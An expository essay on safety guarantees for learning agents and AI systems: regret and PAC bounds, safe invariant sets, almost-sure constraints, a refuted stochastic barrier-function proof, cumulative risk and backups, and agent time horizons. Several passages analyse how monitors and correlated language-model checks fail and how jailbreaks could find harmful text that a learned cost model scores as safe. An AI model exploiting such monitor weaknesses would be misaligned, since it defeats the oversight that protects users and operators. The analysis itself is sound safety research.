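Much of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns how many mistakes an agent makes while it learns. For episode k, let the gap Δ(k) be the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent uses, scaled so that the largest possible gap is 1. Regret after T episodes is the sum Δ(1) + … + Δ(T). It is *sublinear* if the average gap, which is regret divided by T, tends to zero as T grows.

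Regret is a sum, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. A regret of 100 could come from 100 episodes with the worst policy, at a gap of 1 each, or from 10,000 episodes with a gap of 0.01. Any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, also allows infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues show this by constructing an algorithm that plays the best policy except when the bound has grown enough to allow another bad episode. If the bound is the square root of T, the algorithm can use the worst policy in every square-numbered episode. If the bound grows like the base-two logarithm of T, it can do so in episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which amounts to only 39 bad episodes in the first trillion but continues indefinitely. Dann and colleagues warn that in medicine, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the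 worst treatment.

An algorithm that keeps its *expected* regret sublinear in every problem cannot avoid some of these mistakes. Suppose the first of two options succeeds 55 per cent of the time. The second succeeds 50 per cent of the time in one world and 60 per cent in another. If the algorithm has some chance of trying the second option only finitely often in the first world, it has some chance of doing the same in the second world, because the finitely many results it sees there could be identical. Its chance of success is then five percentage points lower than it could be in almost every episode, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T. So in the first world it must almost surely keep trying the worse option forever. Cohen and colleagues' proof uses similar reasoning, but here each mistake loses one episode's reward instead of the agent's future.

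A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound limits the number of episodes in which the gap between the agent's policy and the best one is larger than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, there are at most F such episodes. The bound does not restrict smaller gaps, so an algorithm can have a gap of ε/2 in every episode forever, and many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. All gaps above ε count the same, however large they are. The bound also does not restrict what happens in the runs that make up the remaining probability δ.

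Dann and colleagues' stricter criterion, *Uniform-PAC*, requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε for every ε > 0 at once. Suppose the limit is 100/ε². Then at most 400 episodes have a gap above 0.5, at most 10,000 have one above 0.1, and at most a million have one above 0.01. The gap must therefore tend to zero. The k-th largest gap is also at most 10/√k, so regret over T episodes is at most 20√T.

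That calculation orders the gaps by size, not time, so one of the 400 worst episodes could still be the billionth. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in round t is at most F(t) for every t at once. The guarantee is useful only if F(t) shrinks as t grows, and the best possible rate across all problems is roughly 1/√t.

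The table applies four such limits to possible sequences of gaps, ignoring the failure probability δ. The PAC limit allows at most 10,000 episodes with a gap above 0.1. The Uniform-PAC limit allows at most 100/ε² episodes with a gap above ε, for every ε > 0. The last-iterate limit allows a gap of at most 10/√k in episode k.

| Gap in episode k | Regret at most 20√T | PAC | Uniform-PAC | Last-iterate |
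|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if k is a square number, otherwise 0 | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.05 in every episode | Fails | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in the billionth episode, otherwise 0 | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 5/√k, or 1 if that is smaller | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |

By the billionth episode, the last-iterate limit allows a gap of only about 0.0003.

Some familiar algorithms fall short of this standard because of how they explore. Optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward of options they have rarely tried. In many of them the bonus grows slowly with time, so they retry neglected options infinitely often. One variant, lil'UCB, avoids this and has a near-optimal Uniform-PAC bound. Even so, the last-iterate paper gives two-option problems in which its gap at some late round t is of order t^(−1/4) or more. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 at round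 100 million, compared with 0.0001 for the best rate. Elimination algorithms come close to the best rate by permanently dropping an option once the evidence against it is strong enough.

An elimination algorithm has to try each option before it can drop it. In the table's example, the last-iterate limit doesn't restrict the gap until after episode 100. That may be acceptable when a bad choice loses one episode's reward, but not when it destroys the only copy of a file. Kosoy points out that results about episodes usually avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment resets after every episode or by taking the agent's earlier choices as given in each episode's comparison. With the second kind of comparison, an agent that has entered a trap can still have sublinear regret, for the same reason that it can be asymptotically optimal.

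A small gap also does not guarantee safety unless the reward reflects every violation. If a policy earns the most reward by deleting files whose loss the reward function does not count, its gap is zero.

### Excesses that shrink but never stop

Limit guarantees also appear in recent work on monitoring deployed AI systems. *CENTRY* rates the risk from a system's data, hardware and models on a scale from zero to one and adjusts how the system uses them. Each component has a risk budget, and its excess is the amount by which its rating exceeds that budget. Let W(t) be the sum of the three squared excesses at step t. One result assumes that, given what has happened so far, W is expected to fall by at least a fixed fraction α at each step, apart from an error. If the expected errors have a finite sum, W(t) tends to zero almost surely.

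Banerjee and Raju, who developed the model, note that this does not mean violations ever cease. Suppose one component exceeds its budget by 1/t at step t. The excess is 0.001 at step 1,000 and 0.000001 at step one million, so it tends to zero, and the errors this requires have a finite total. Yet the system is over budget at every step. A slight excess may be harmless if the budget includes a safety margin, but not if crossing it triggers something irreversible.

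When the numbers are known, the same assumption can be used to bound the risk at a particular step. If α is 0.1 and there are no errors, the expected value of W falls by at least a tenth at every step. It starts no higher than 3, so after 200 steps the chance that any component is over budget by 0.01 or more is at most about 0.002 per cent.

The errors in real systems are unlikely to have a finite total. Banerjee and Raju say that a finite total may be plausible once a well-controlled learning process settles down, but not for systems that keep changing. If the errors are only known to stay below a constant, W need not tend to zero. With α at 0.1 and errors of up to 0.001 per step, the expected value of W is at most 0.01 in the long run, which allows one component to stay 0.1 over budget indefinitely.

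All of these results concern the ratings, and a component's true risk can exceed its budget while its rating looks acceptable. *CENTRY* uses a separate bound for this, adding the probability of such a miss to the probability that the rating is over the limit. If a miss has a 1 per cent probability at every step, the bound on the true risk never falls below 1 per cent, even if the ratings stay within budget forever.

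## Guarantees of never violating, with probability one

A whole-run guarantee rules out any constant risk per step above zero because, as with the agent service, the chance of never violating would shrink to zero over time. At 10,000 steps a day, even a one-in-a-billion risk per step brings that chance below a half after 190 years. A constant risk must therefore be exactly zero, in which case the union bound gives a risk of 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0 for the whole run.

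Designers can therefore prove a whole-run guarantee one step at a time, as long as there are countably many steps. The union bound doesn't apply in continuous time, because there are uncountably many instants. For example, in Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous random noise, a path that starts at 1 has probability zero of being exactly at 0 at any later instant chosen in advance, yet it almost surely reaches 0 at some time.

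### Finding the safe states

A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong in it. A car that is going too fast to stop before a wall hasn't hit the wall yet, but the driver can no longer prevent it. To find such states, designers work backwards from the violations:

1. Forbid every action that has any chance of causing a violation immediately.
2. Mark as unsafe every state in which the agent has no permitted action left.
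3. Forbid every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The remaining states form a *safe invariant set*. The agent has at least one permitted action in every state in the set, and no permitted action leads out of it. If the agent starts in the set and takes only permitted actions, its risk is zero at every step and therefore over the whole run.

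Suppose an agent looks after a file. If the only copy is on a failing disk, every action risks losing the file, so that state is unsafe. If the only copy is on a healthy disk, the agent must not wait, because the disk might start to fail. It can safely make a second copy at once, provided copying always works. With two copies, it can safely delete one, because it can always copy the other again.

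Any nonzero probability, however small, has the same effect on this procedure. If copying has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving a single copy on a failing disk, the single-copy state becomes unsafe and the agent may no longer delete anything. If both disks might also fail together whatever the agent does, no state is safe and no policy can give a whole-run guarantee. In practice, such guarantees usually depend on a model that assigns probability zero to some very unlikely events.

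For robots moving through continuous space, a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a similar set. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a neural network to compute such a set for dangers that a person describes in words, such as collisions with certain objects. The aim is only to reduce violations, not to rule them out.

### Learning which actions to forbid

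Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, encode the safe set in a barrier function. It is 0 for an action in a given state if some policy can keep the agent safe forever afterwards, and −∞ if none can. Adding this term to the expected reward gives any policy with a chance of violation a value of −∞. A violation with probability zero would contribute zero times infinity, which is undefined, so they define the penalty as a limit, subtracting λ for each violation and letting λ grow. The penalty stays at zero for a policy with no risk of violation and grows without bound for any other policy. The safe policies are exactly those that never take an action whose barrier value is −∞.

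An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn these marks. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give a method for this in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. The agent starts by treating every action as safe and tries actions at random. It rules out an action if damage follows at once, or if the action leads to a state where it has already ruled out every action. It never rules out a safe action, and it finds all the unsafe ones in a finite expected number of tries. With 100 states, 4 actions in each, no possible transition that has a probability below 1 per cent, and a lag of up to four steps before damage shows, their bound on that number is about 1.2 million, which they describe as loose.

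The drawback of learning is called *exposure*, the number of times the agent tries an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. If a button causes damage with probability 1/1,000, the agent presses it 1,000 times on average before dropping it, and only the last press does damage. When there are many states, each violation rules out one more action in one state, so the example with 100 states can't produce more than 400 violations.

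During learning, the agent has only a limit guarantee with a cap on the number of violations. Castellano and colleagues accept that a method that starts without a model can't avoid unsafe events in training. A cap of 400 violations may be tolerable if each one is a double charge, but not if each one is a deleted file. Their theorem also assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at will, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in the real world.

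The agent also can't tell when it has found every unsafe action, since an action that has never led to a violation may still be able to cause one. If the designers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent, they can stop after about 9.5 million tries and be 99.9 per cent confident that no unsafe action remains. The remaining 0.1 per cent is their doubt about whether the policy they deploy is safe with probability one.

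Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. After two million episodes of learning the barrier, the robot learned the task and reached the goal in all 100 test runs. A standard learning agent succeeded in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000. The comparison doesn't count the first robot's crashes while it learned the barrier, so it shows that a known safe set helps with later tasks, but not that the method reduces crashes overall.

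### A fixed budget of damage

Some requirements allow a limited number of violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* gives the general method behind the earlier example in which an agent goes left exactly five times. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because the state is the same before the first move as before the sixth. The method therefore adds the remaining budget, the number of violations still allowed, to the state. Exceeding the budget then counts as the violation, and the safe-set construction applies as before.

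Each action a in state s has a minimal budget k(s, a), the smallest number of units of damage that is enough to cover the worst case if the agent acts well afterwards:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [c + min over actions a′ of k(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the right values in the limit. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k(s, a).

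Suppose that retrying a failed payment can charge a customer twice. If the agent can hand the case to a person afterwards and never has to retry again, a retry needs a budget of one. If it has to retry failed payments forever, the calculation gives 1, then 2, then 3, without end, so no finite budget is enough, whether the chance of a double charge is one in ten or one in a billion. For the same reason, the agent service with its constant one-in-a-million risk can't keep to any fixed number of violations with probability one.

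The guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible, so engineers don't have to estimate probabilities accurately. But they need to see every possible transition at least once, and to work out how many samples that takes, they have to know a minimum probability for any possible transition. With 100 states, 4 actions and a minimum of 1 per cent, 1,820 samples of each action in each state reveal every possible transition with probability at least 99.9 per cent. With a minimum of one in a million, the number rises to 18.2 million. If that minimum is wrong and one transition has a probability of one in a billion, 18.2 million samples will miss it 98 per cent of the time.

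### Carrying the safety allowance in the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to costs of any size and to continuous states. The agent starts each episode with a safety allowance, subtracts each cost as it arises and keeps the remainder as part of its state. Once the remainder falls below zero, the agent receives a penalty.

A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), illustrates why the agent needs this information. Two paths lead a robot through a hazardous area, and the robot can follow either one without exceeding its time limit there. But it can exceed the limit if it switches paths where they cross, so the right move at the crossing depends on how much of the allowed time it has already used.

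With an infinite penalty, if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it meets the limit with probability one, because any chance of overspending would make its expected cost infinite. A computer can't train with infinite numbers, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n. They prove only that the best achievable cost approaches that of the infinite problem as n grows. At any particular n, the best policy may still take a risk. If a shortcut saves one unit of cost and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation with a total penalty of 200, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. A total penalty above 1,000 would deter it, but if the risk were one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed a million.

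Very large penalties can also cause problems in training. In a task with a double pendulum, increasing the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this rise to numerical problems. Policies for a simpler pendulum stayed within the limit in every test run, while a few runs exceeded it in a more complicated navigation task. The exact theorem applies to the best policy for an infinite penalty, but training used finite penalties and did not produce the best policy.

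The theorem also does not cover violations during training. The follow-up says that avoiding them completely is nearly impossible when the agent starts without a model. It proposes starting with a very strict allowance and loosening it gradually, with a controller that tightens it again if costs rise too far. This reduced violations during training in the experiments, but it does not guarantee that there will be none.

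### What a discount permits

The theory of Sauté RL allows later safety costs to count for less than earlier ones. Such discounting is routine for rewards, but discounting safety costs changes what a safety constraint forbids.

Suppose each violation costs 1, the cost shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the discounted total must stay at or below 1 with probability one. An agent that is clean until step 459, counting from step 0, can then commit a violation at every step forever. Its total is

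0.99^459 + 0.99^460 + 0.99^461 + … = 0.99^459 / 0.01 ≈ 0.992.

At 10,000 steps a day, the agent has to behave for just over an hour.

This happens because the remaining allowance, measured in violations at the current step, grows by about 1 per cent after every clean step. By step 459 it has grown from 1 to 100.8. An allowance of 100 is enough for one violation per step indefinitely, because the growth replaces what each violation uses up.

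A smaller positive limit only delays permanent violation, which can still begin at step 917 if the discounted total must stay at or below 0.01. A limit of zero forbids every violation, because any violation adds a positive cost. Without a discount, a limit of 1 allows a single violation in the whole run. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to one in their experiments, which avoids this problem, but a reader who sees only "satisfied almost surely" cannot tell which constraint is meant.

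### A proof that failed

Engineers who control continuously moving machines often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a car, h could be the distance from the side of its lane. Without noise, the system stays safe if the controller never lets h fall at a rate greater than its current value. At h = 0.1 it may fall by at most 0.1 per second, and at h = 0.01 by at most 0.01 per second, so it never reaches zero.

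*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) extended this rule to systems with random noise by applying it to the expected rate of change of h. It claimed that the system would then stay in the safe region for all time with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this claim.

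Their counterexample is plain Brownian motion with no control. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h is x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h inside the region, so the rule holds. But a path that starts at x = 1 has a 32 per cent chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92 per cent chance within 100, and it almost surely crosses eventually.

The mistake was in an induction over time intervals. Clark's proof compared h with a simpler process by cutting time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level. It established the comparison on one interval after another, but the intervals cover all of time only if the crossing moments tend to infinity. In Brownian motion they don't. Shortly after a path reaches a level, it is equally likely to be above or below it, so the chance that it crosses back immediately is at least one half. By a zero–one law, this chance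 is either zero or one, so it must be one. The same argument applies to every later crossing, so all the crossing moments in the proof's sequence almost surely coincide, and the induction never gets past the first one.

So and colleagues list five later papers that used the false guarantee. Another paper had used the same barrier but claimed safety only over a finite time.

Clark's paper also had a theorem about *reciprocal* barrier functions, such as B = 1/h, which grow to infinity at the edge. Its condition limits the expected growth of B. The original proof used the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither complete it nor find a counterexample to the theorem, so they proved the theorem another way. They showed that, with high probability, B stays below a process whose expected value grows only linearly with time. The chance that B exceeds K by a given time shrinks to zero as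 K grows, so B has probability zero of becoming infinite by then. This holds for times 1, 2, 3 and so on, so by the union bound B has probability zero of ever becoming infinite.

### How hard a controller has to push

The reciprocal rule works because it demands a much stronger push near the edge. Some engineers had attributed its success to the fact that the push can grow without limit, but So and colleagues show that this isn't enough. What matters is how fast it grows. Suppose the noise has constant strength σ and the push away from the edge is γσ²/h^p at distance h, with γ above zero:

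- If p is below 1, the system has a positive chance of reaching the edge, even though the push grows without limit.
- If p equals 1, the system almost surely never reaches the edge when γ is at least 1/2, but it can when γ is smaller.
- If p is above 1, the system almost surely never reaches the edge.

With p = 1 and γ = 1/2, h behaves like the distance between a fixed point and a Brownian path in the plane. The path almost surely never hits the point, but it comes arbitrarily close. A guarantee of never reaching the edge therefore does not imply a safety margin.

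With σ = 1, this minimum push is 50 at a distance of 0.01 and 5,000 at a distance of 0.0001. A push of 1/√h would be only 10 and 100 at those distances, so the system could cross the edge. The reciprocal rule with B = 1/h requires a push of roughly 1/h close to the edge, which is twice the minimum.

Every real motor has limited force. If the noise keeps some fixed strength all the way to the edge, a controller with limited force always leaves a positive chance of reaching the edge. A car in a lane with two edges would then almost surely leave the lane eventually, because from every position its chance of leaving within the next minute is above some fixed positive number. A controller with limited force can guarantee safety for the whole run only if the disturbances are also limited or fade out near the edge.

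Digital controllers have a similar problem because they act at intervals. Suppose a controller brings a machine back to six standard deviations from an edge before each disturbance, 1,000 times a second. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, each has about a one-in-a-billion chance of pushing the machine over the edge, so the first crossing comes after about 12 days on average. Assuming that no disturbance exceeds five standard deviations would give a guarantee for the whole run without making the machine any safer.

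### Almost-sure claims for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the method of Sauté RL to text. Its system, InferenceGuard, steers a language model's choice of words without changing the model. Each token, a word or part of a word, counts as an action. A separate model assigns a safety cost to the text so far, and the system tracks how much of the response's allowance remains.

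Their theorem matches the one in Sauté RL. If the best policy under an infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, its responses stay within the allowance with probability one. The paper also explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is a weaker claim because a probability that approaches one as the penalty grows can be below one at every finite penalty.

The working system generates several continuations at a time and keeps the most promising. A small network predicts whether each is likely to end within the allowance. If none looks safe, the system tries again and avoids the tokens that failed, but after a set number of rounds it continues with the candidates it has. The theorem doesn't cover this search, which can run out of attempts before it finds a safe response.

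The tests counted a response as safe if its total cost was at most 10 according to a learned cost model from the Safe RLHF project. On a standard set of test prompts, 91.04 per cent of responses met this limit with Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and 100 per cent did with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. Both rates were the highest among the methods compared. At 10,000 responses a day, about 900 of Alpaca-7B's would still exceed the limit.

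The same cost model trained the small network, guided the search and scored the results. The 100 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about harmful responses to which the cost model wrongly gives a low cost, and a search for low-cost text may favour those responses. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work, but an attacker would have reason to look for harmful text with a low cost.

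Accepting a guarantee weaker than probability one doesn't remove this dependence on a judge. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks bounds on the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt. This target is more realistic, but an outside judge, such as another language model or a human moderator, still decides what counts as harmful.

### When the model is wrong

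All of these guarantees are conditional on a model, whether it is a list of possible transitions, a limit on disturbances or a learned measure of harm. If the model is right, the probability of a violation is zero. The overall probability is therefore

P(violation) = P(model wrong) × P(violation if the model is wrong).

If a wrong model leaves the agent with a constant risk per step, then over an endless run the second factor equals one. The lifetime risk is then the probability the engineers assign to the model being wrong, as it was for the possibly perfect agent. Better proofs from the same model would not reduce this risk. That would take evidence about the model itself or a second safeguard that doesn't rely on the model.

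A single violation shows that the model is wrong. Engineers can correct the model and compute a new safe set after a violation such as a double charge, but the correction comes too late for a file whose only copy was lost.

The formula also counts the risk of a wrong model only once. An agent that runs for years gets new tools, software and kinds of request, and each change can make an accurate model wrong. If every monthly update has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a missing transition, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 11 per cent. That chance tends to one as the number of such updates grows.

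## How a small risk per episode adds up

The agent service's one-in-a-million risk per episode adds up to a 97 per cent risk within a year. An operator can also use the formula behind that figure to work out how long a clean record is likely to last and how small the risk per episode has to be to keep the total risk acceptable.

### Independent episodes

If every episode has probability p of a violation, independently of the others, one episode stays clean with probability 1 − p and n episodes in a row stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk is therefore

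1 − (1 − p)^n.

When np is small, the probability of at least one violation is close to np, the expected number of violations. For larger n, 1 − e^(−np) is a better approximation, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The agent service averages 0.01 violations a day, so the two approximations hardly differ over one day. Over a year, np is 3.65, which cannot be a probability, while 1 − e^(−3.65) is 97.4 per cent.

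The cumulative risk reaches one half after about ln 2 / p episodes, or 0.693/p. This is the *half-life* of a clean record. For the agent service it is about 693,000 episodes, so half of all such services have a violation within 69 days. The average time to a first violation is longer, at 100 days, because a few services stay clean for a very long time. When the risk per episode is constant, a clean record doesn't lower the risk of a later violation. Among services that get through their first year without a violation, half have one in the next 69 days.

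To keep the risk over a year to 1 per cent, the operator needs an expected count of about 0.01 for the whole year instead of for each day. The risk per episode must then be about 2.7 in a billion, 1/365 of the earlier figure.

The formula depends on the number of episodes, not on elapsed time, so running many copies of an agent shortens the time to a failure in proportion. A hundred copies of the service handle a million episodes a day, and the half-life of their joint record is less than 17 hours. Running an agent faster has the same effect. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which argues that near-perfect reliability is out of reach for highly capable AI systems, considers a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with a one-in-a-billion error rate. It would average one error every 11.6 days. Keeping its risk over a year to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about three in ten trillion.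 The example is alarming largely because the paper counts each error as a catastrophic failure. If only one error in a million were catastrophic, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 32,000 years.

### The dividing line

Now let the risk change from one episode to the next. Episode k has a violation with probability p(k), independently of the others, and no episode is certain to have one. The chance of never having a violation is the endless product

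(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3)) × …

This product is positive exactly when the risks are summable.

Suppose first that the total is infinite. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the chance of a clean record through episode n is at most e^(−(p(1) + … + p(n))). The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so this chance tends to zero.

Suppose instead that the total is finite. Then from some episode m onward, the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so by the union bound, the chance of no violation in those episodes is more than one half. The chance of no violation before episode m is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Since the two stretches are independent, there is a positive chance of no violation at all.

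Even if the risk per episode shrinks to zero, the probability of eventual failure can still be one. If the risk at episode k is 1/k, starting from k = 2, the chance of no failure through episode n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n−1)/n, which equals 1/n and tends to zero. With the earlier risk of 1/k², the chance of never failing is 1/2.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) studies this question for anything that has to last, such as computer data, a species or a civilisation. Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if their infinite product is greater than zero. In one example, the chance of surviving the first year is s, and the chances for later years are s^b, s^(b²) and so on, with b between zero and one, so the risk falls each year. The powers add up to 1/(1 − b), so the chance of surviving forever equals the chance of surviving 1/(1 − b) years at the first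 year's risk. Eubanks calls this number the "years at risk". With b = 0.6, it is 2.5 years.

At that rate of improvement, a service that starts with a 1 per cent yearly risk has a 97.5 per cent chance of never committing a violation. The agent service, which starts with a 97 per cent yearly risk, has about a 0.01 per cent chance. Both chances are above zero, but most of the risk comes early, before the improvement has had much effect.

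Even when the risks add up to an infinite total, a violation can remain unlikely for a very long time. Suppose a service's risk of a violation is 1 per cent in its first year, 1/2 per cent in its second, 1/3 per cent in its third and so on. It will almost surely commit a violation eventually, but its cumulative risk is only about 7 per cent after a thousand years and takes more than 10^29 years to reach 50 per cent.

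### Backup copies

One way to make a risk shrink over time is to keep adding copies of whatever has to survive. In Eubanks's example, someone stores data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second and so on, in independent locations. Each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner rebuilds failed drives from the ones that still work. The data disappear only if every drive fails in the same year, which has probability 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. These risks have a finite total, and the data survive forever with probability 28.9 per cent.

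The number of copies can grow much more slowly than this. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) prove in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that logarithmic growth can be enough. If each copy has an independent probability μ of disappearing in a given period, all N copies disappear with probability μ^N. With log_a(t) copies in period t, that probability is a power of t, and the risks over all periods have a finite sum if 1 < a < 1/μ.

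Suppose each copy of a file has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the owner keeps 2 × log₁₀(t) copies in year t, rounded up. The chance of losing them all in year t is at most 1/t². The owner needs two copies in year 10, four in year 100 and only twelve in year one million. From year 100 onward, the chance of ever losing the file is at most 1 per cent. With half as many copies, the risk in year t would be close to 1/t, and the owner would almost surely lose the file eventually.

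These results require the copies to fail independently, or nearly so. A few extra copies can make up for a modest tendency to fail together. In a simplified model by Sandberg and Armstrong, where half of the copies always survive or disappear together, six copies are as safe as four independent ones. But if some event could destroy all the copies at once, and its probability never falls, no number of copies is enough. With a one-in-10,000 chance of such an event each year, the file's half-life is about 6,900 years whether the owner keeps ten copies or a million.

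Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect it to be the main danger in practice. The cause can be in the backup system itself, such as a bug in the program that detects and replaces lost copies. They suggest running several independent programs of this kind and slowly increasing their number too, but this does not protect against outside events that affect everything at once.

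Copies that behave identically also make the same mistakes. Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which a player either acts or waits on each turn, and acting on a bad turn is fatal. Suppose odd-numbered turns are safe except for the odd multiples of 999. A player who concludes that all odd turns are safe, and acts on each of them, succeeds 499 times and dies on turn 999, as does every exact copy of that player. In a population with varied habits, some players happen to wait on that turn and survive.

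Extra copies of a file protect it because only one has to survive, but extra copies of an AI agent usually increase the risk, because a single violation by any copy breaks the safety requirement. Redundancy helps only when several things must fail together before harm results. If three independent checks examine each action, and each misses one harmful action in a hundred, together they miss one in a million. But if all three use the same language model, and that model cannot recognise one harmful action in a thousand, they miss at least one in a thousand, and so would thirty such checks.

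### Hidden flaws and hazard floors

An agent's episodes are rarely independent, but the dividing line still holds if it is stated in terms of hazards. Let h(k) be the hazard at episode k, the probability of a violation there given that none has happened before. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of a clean record through episode n is always

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

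however the episodes depend on one another. As long as no hazard equals one, the chance of never having a violation is therefore positive exactly when the *hazards* are summable.

An episode's hazard can be very different from its plain risk. Suppose an agent has a hidden flaw with probability r, and the flaw, if present, causes a violation in every episode. Each episode then has a plain risk of r, and these risks add up to infinity. But if the first episode is clean, the flaw is absent, so the hazard is r in the first episode and zero in every later one. The lifetime risk is therefore only r.

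If r is one in a million, this agent averages the same number of violations per day as the agent service. But almost all such agents never commit a violation, and the rare flawed one commits 10,000 a day. A risk of exactly one in a million per episode is therefore compatible with a lifetime risk anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

The possibly perfect agent discussed earlier, which has a 5 per cent chance of being no safer than the agent service, lies between these extremes. Its hazard starts at 50 in a billion and falls to about 1.4 in a billion after a clean year. The agent itself is unchanged, but a clean year is much more likely if it is perfect, so the engineers have more reason to believe that it is.

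Suppose that after every possible clean history, the chance of a violation in the next episode is at least some fixed h > 0. The chance that the first n episodes are all clean is then at most (1 − h)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. A violation therefore eventually occurs with probability one, no matter what the agent learns or how its episodes depend on one another.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that can take irreversible financial actions instantly. In its model, catastrophic actions arrive at a rate Λ that monitoring cannot change, so the probability of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Adding monitors or giving them more authority does not lower this probability, because they learn of the action only after it has happened. Designers can lower the risk by removing the action from the agent's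 options, or by making it take longer than the monitors need to react, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer for an hour.

The paper also explains why a claim of impossibility needs a lower bound on the hazard rather than an average. Suppose half of all agents have a hazard of 2 per cent a day and the other half have none. The average at launch is 1 per cent a day, yet half of the agents never cause a catastrophe.

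### How AI agents fail on longer tasks

The best-known data on how an AI agent's chance of failure builds up come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute of human working time. This would make sense if a long task consisted of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. The 50 per cent horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Under this model, an agent's 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model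 in METR's data at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

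2^(−(t/T)^k).

A shape value k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a value below 1 gives a falling one. Ord was persuaded because every model had a value clearly below 1. The values for AI models clustered around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table shows the chances of success that these values imply.

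| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 × T | Practically zero | 0.002% | 2% |

A falling hazard helps a great deal on long tasks, but the total hazard up to length t is ln 2 × (t/T)^k, which still grows without limit for any k above zero. With k = 0.6, the hazard ten times further into a task is still 40 per cent as high. The chance of success therefore tends to zero as tasks get longer, for both models and people. Ord reports that k has changed little as models have improved. Progress has come from lowering the hazard by the same factor throughout, which lets models complete longer tasks at a given success rate, but their chance of success still tends to zero.

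The data are much less informative about very high success rates. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which, like the Weibull, tends to zero as tasks get longer, but fits slightly better. The two curves nearly agree at intermediate success rates, but the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull and concludes that horizons at very high success rates are deeply uncertain. METR explains in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

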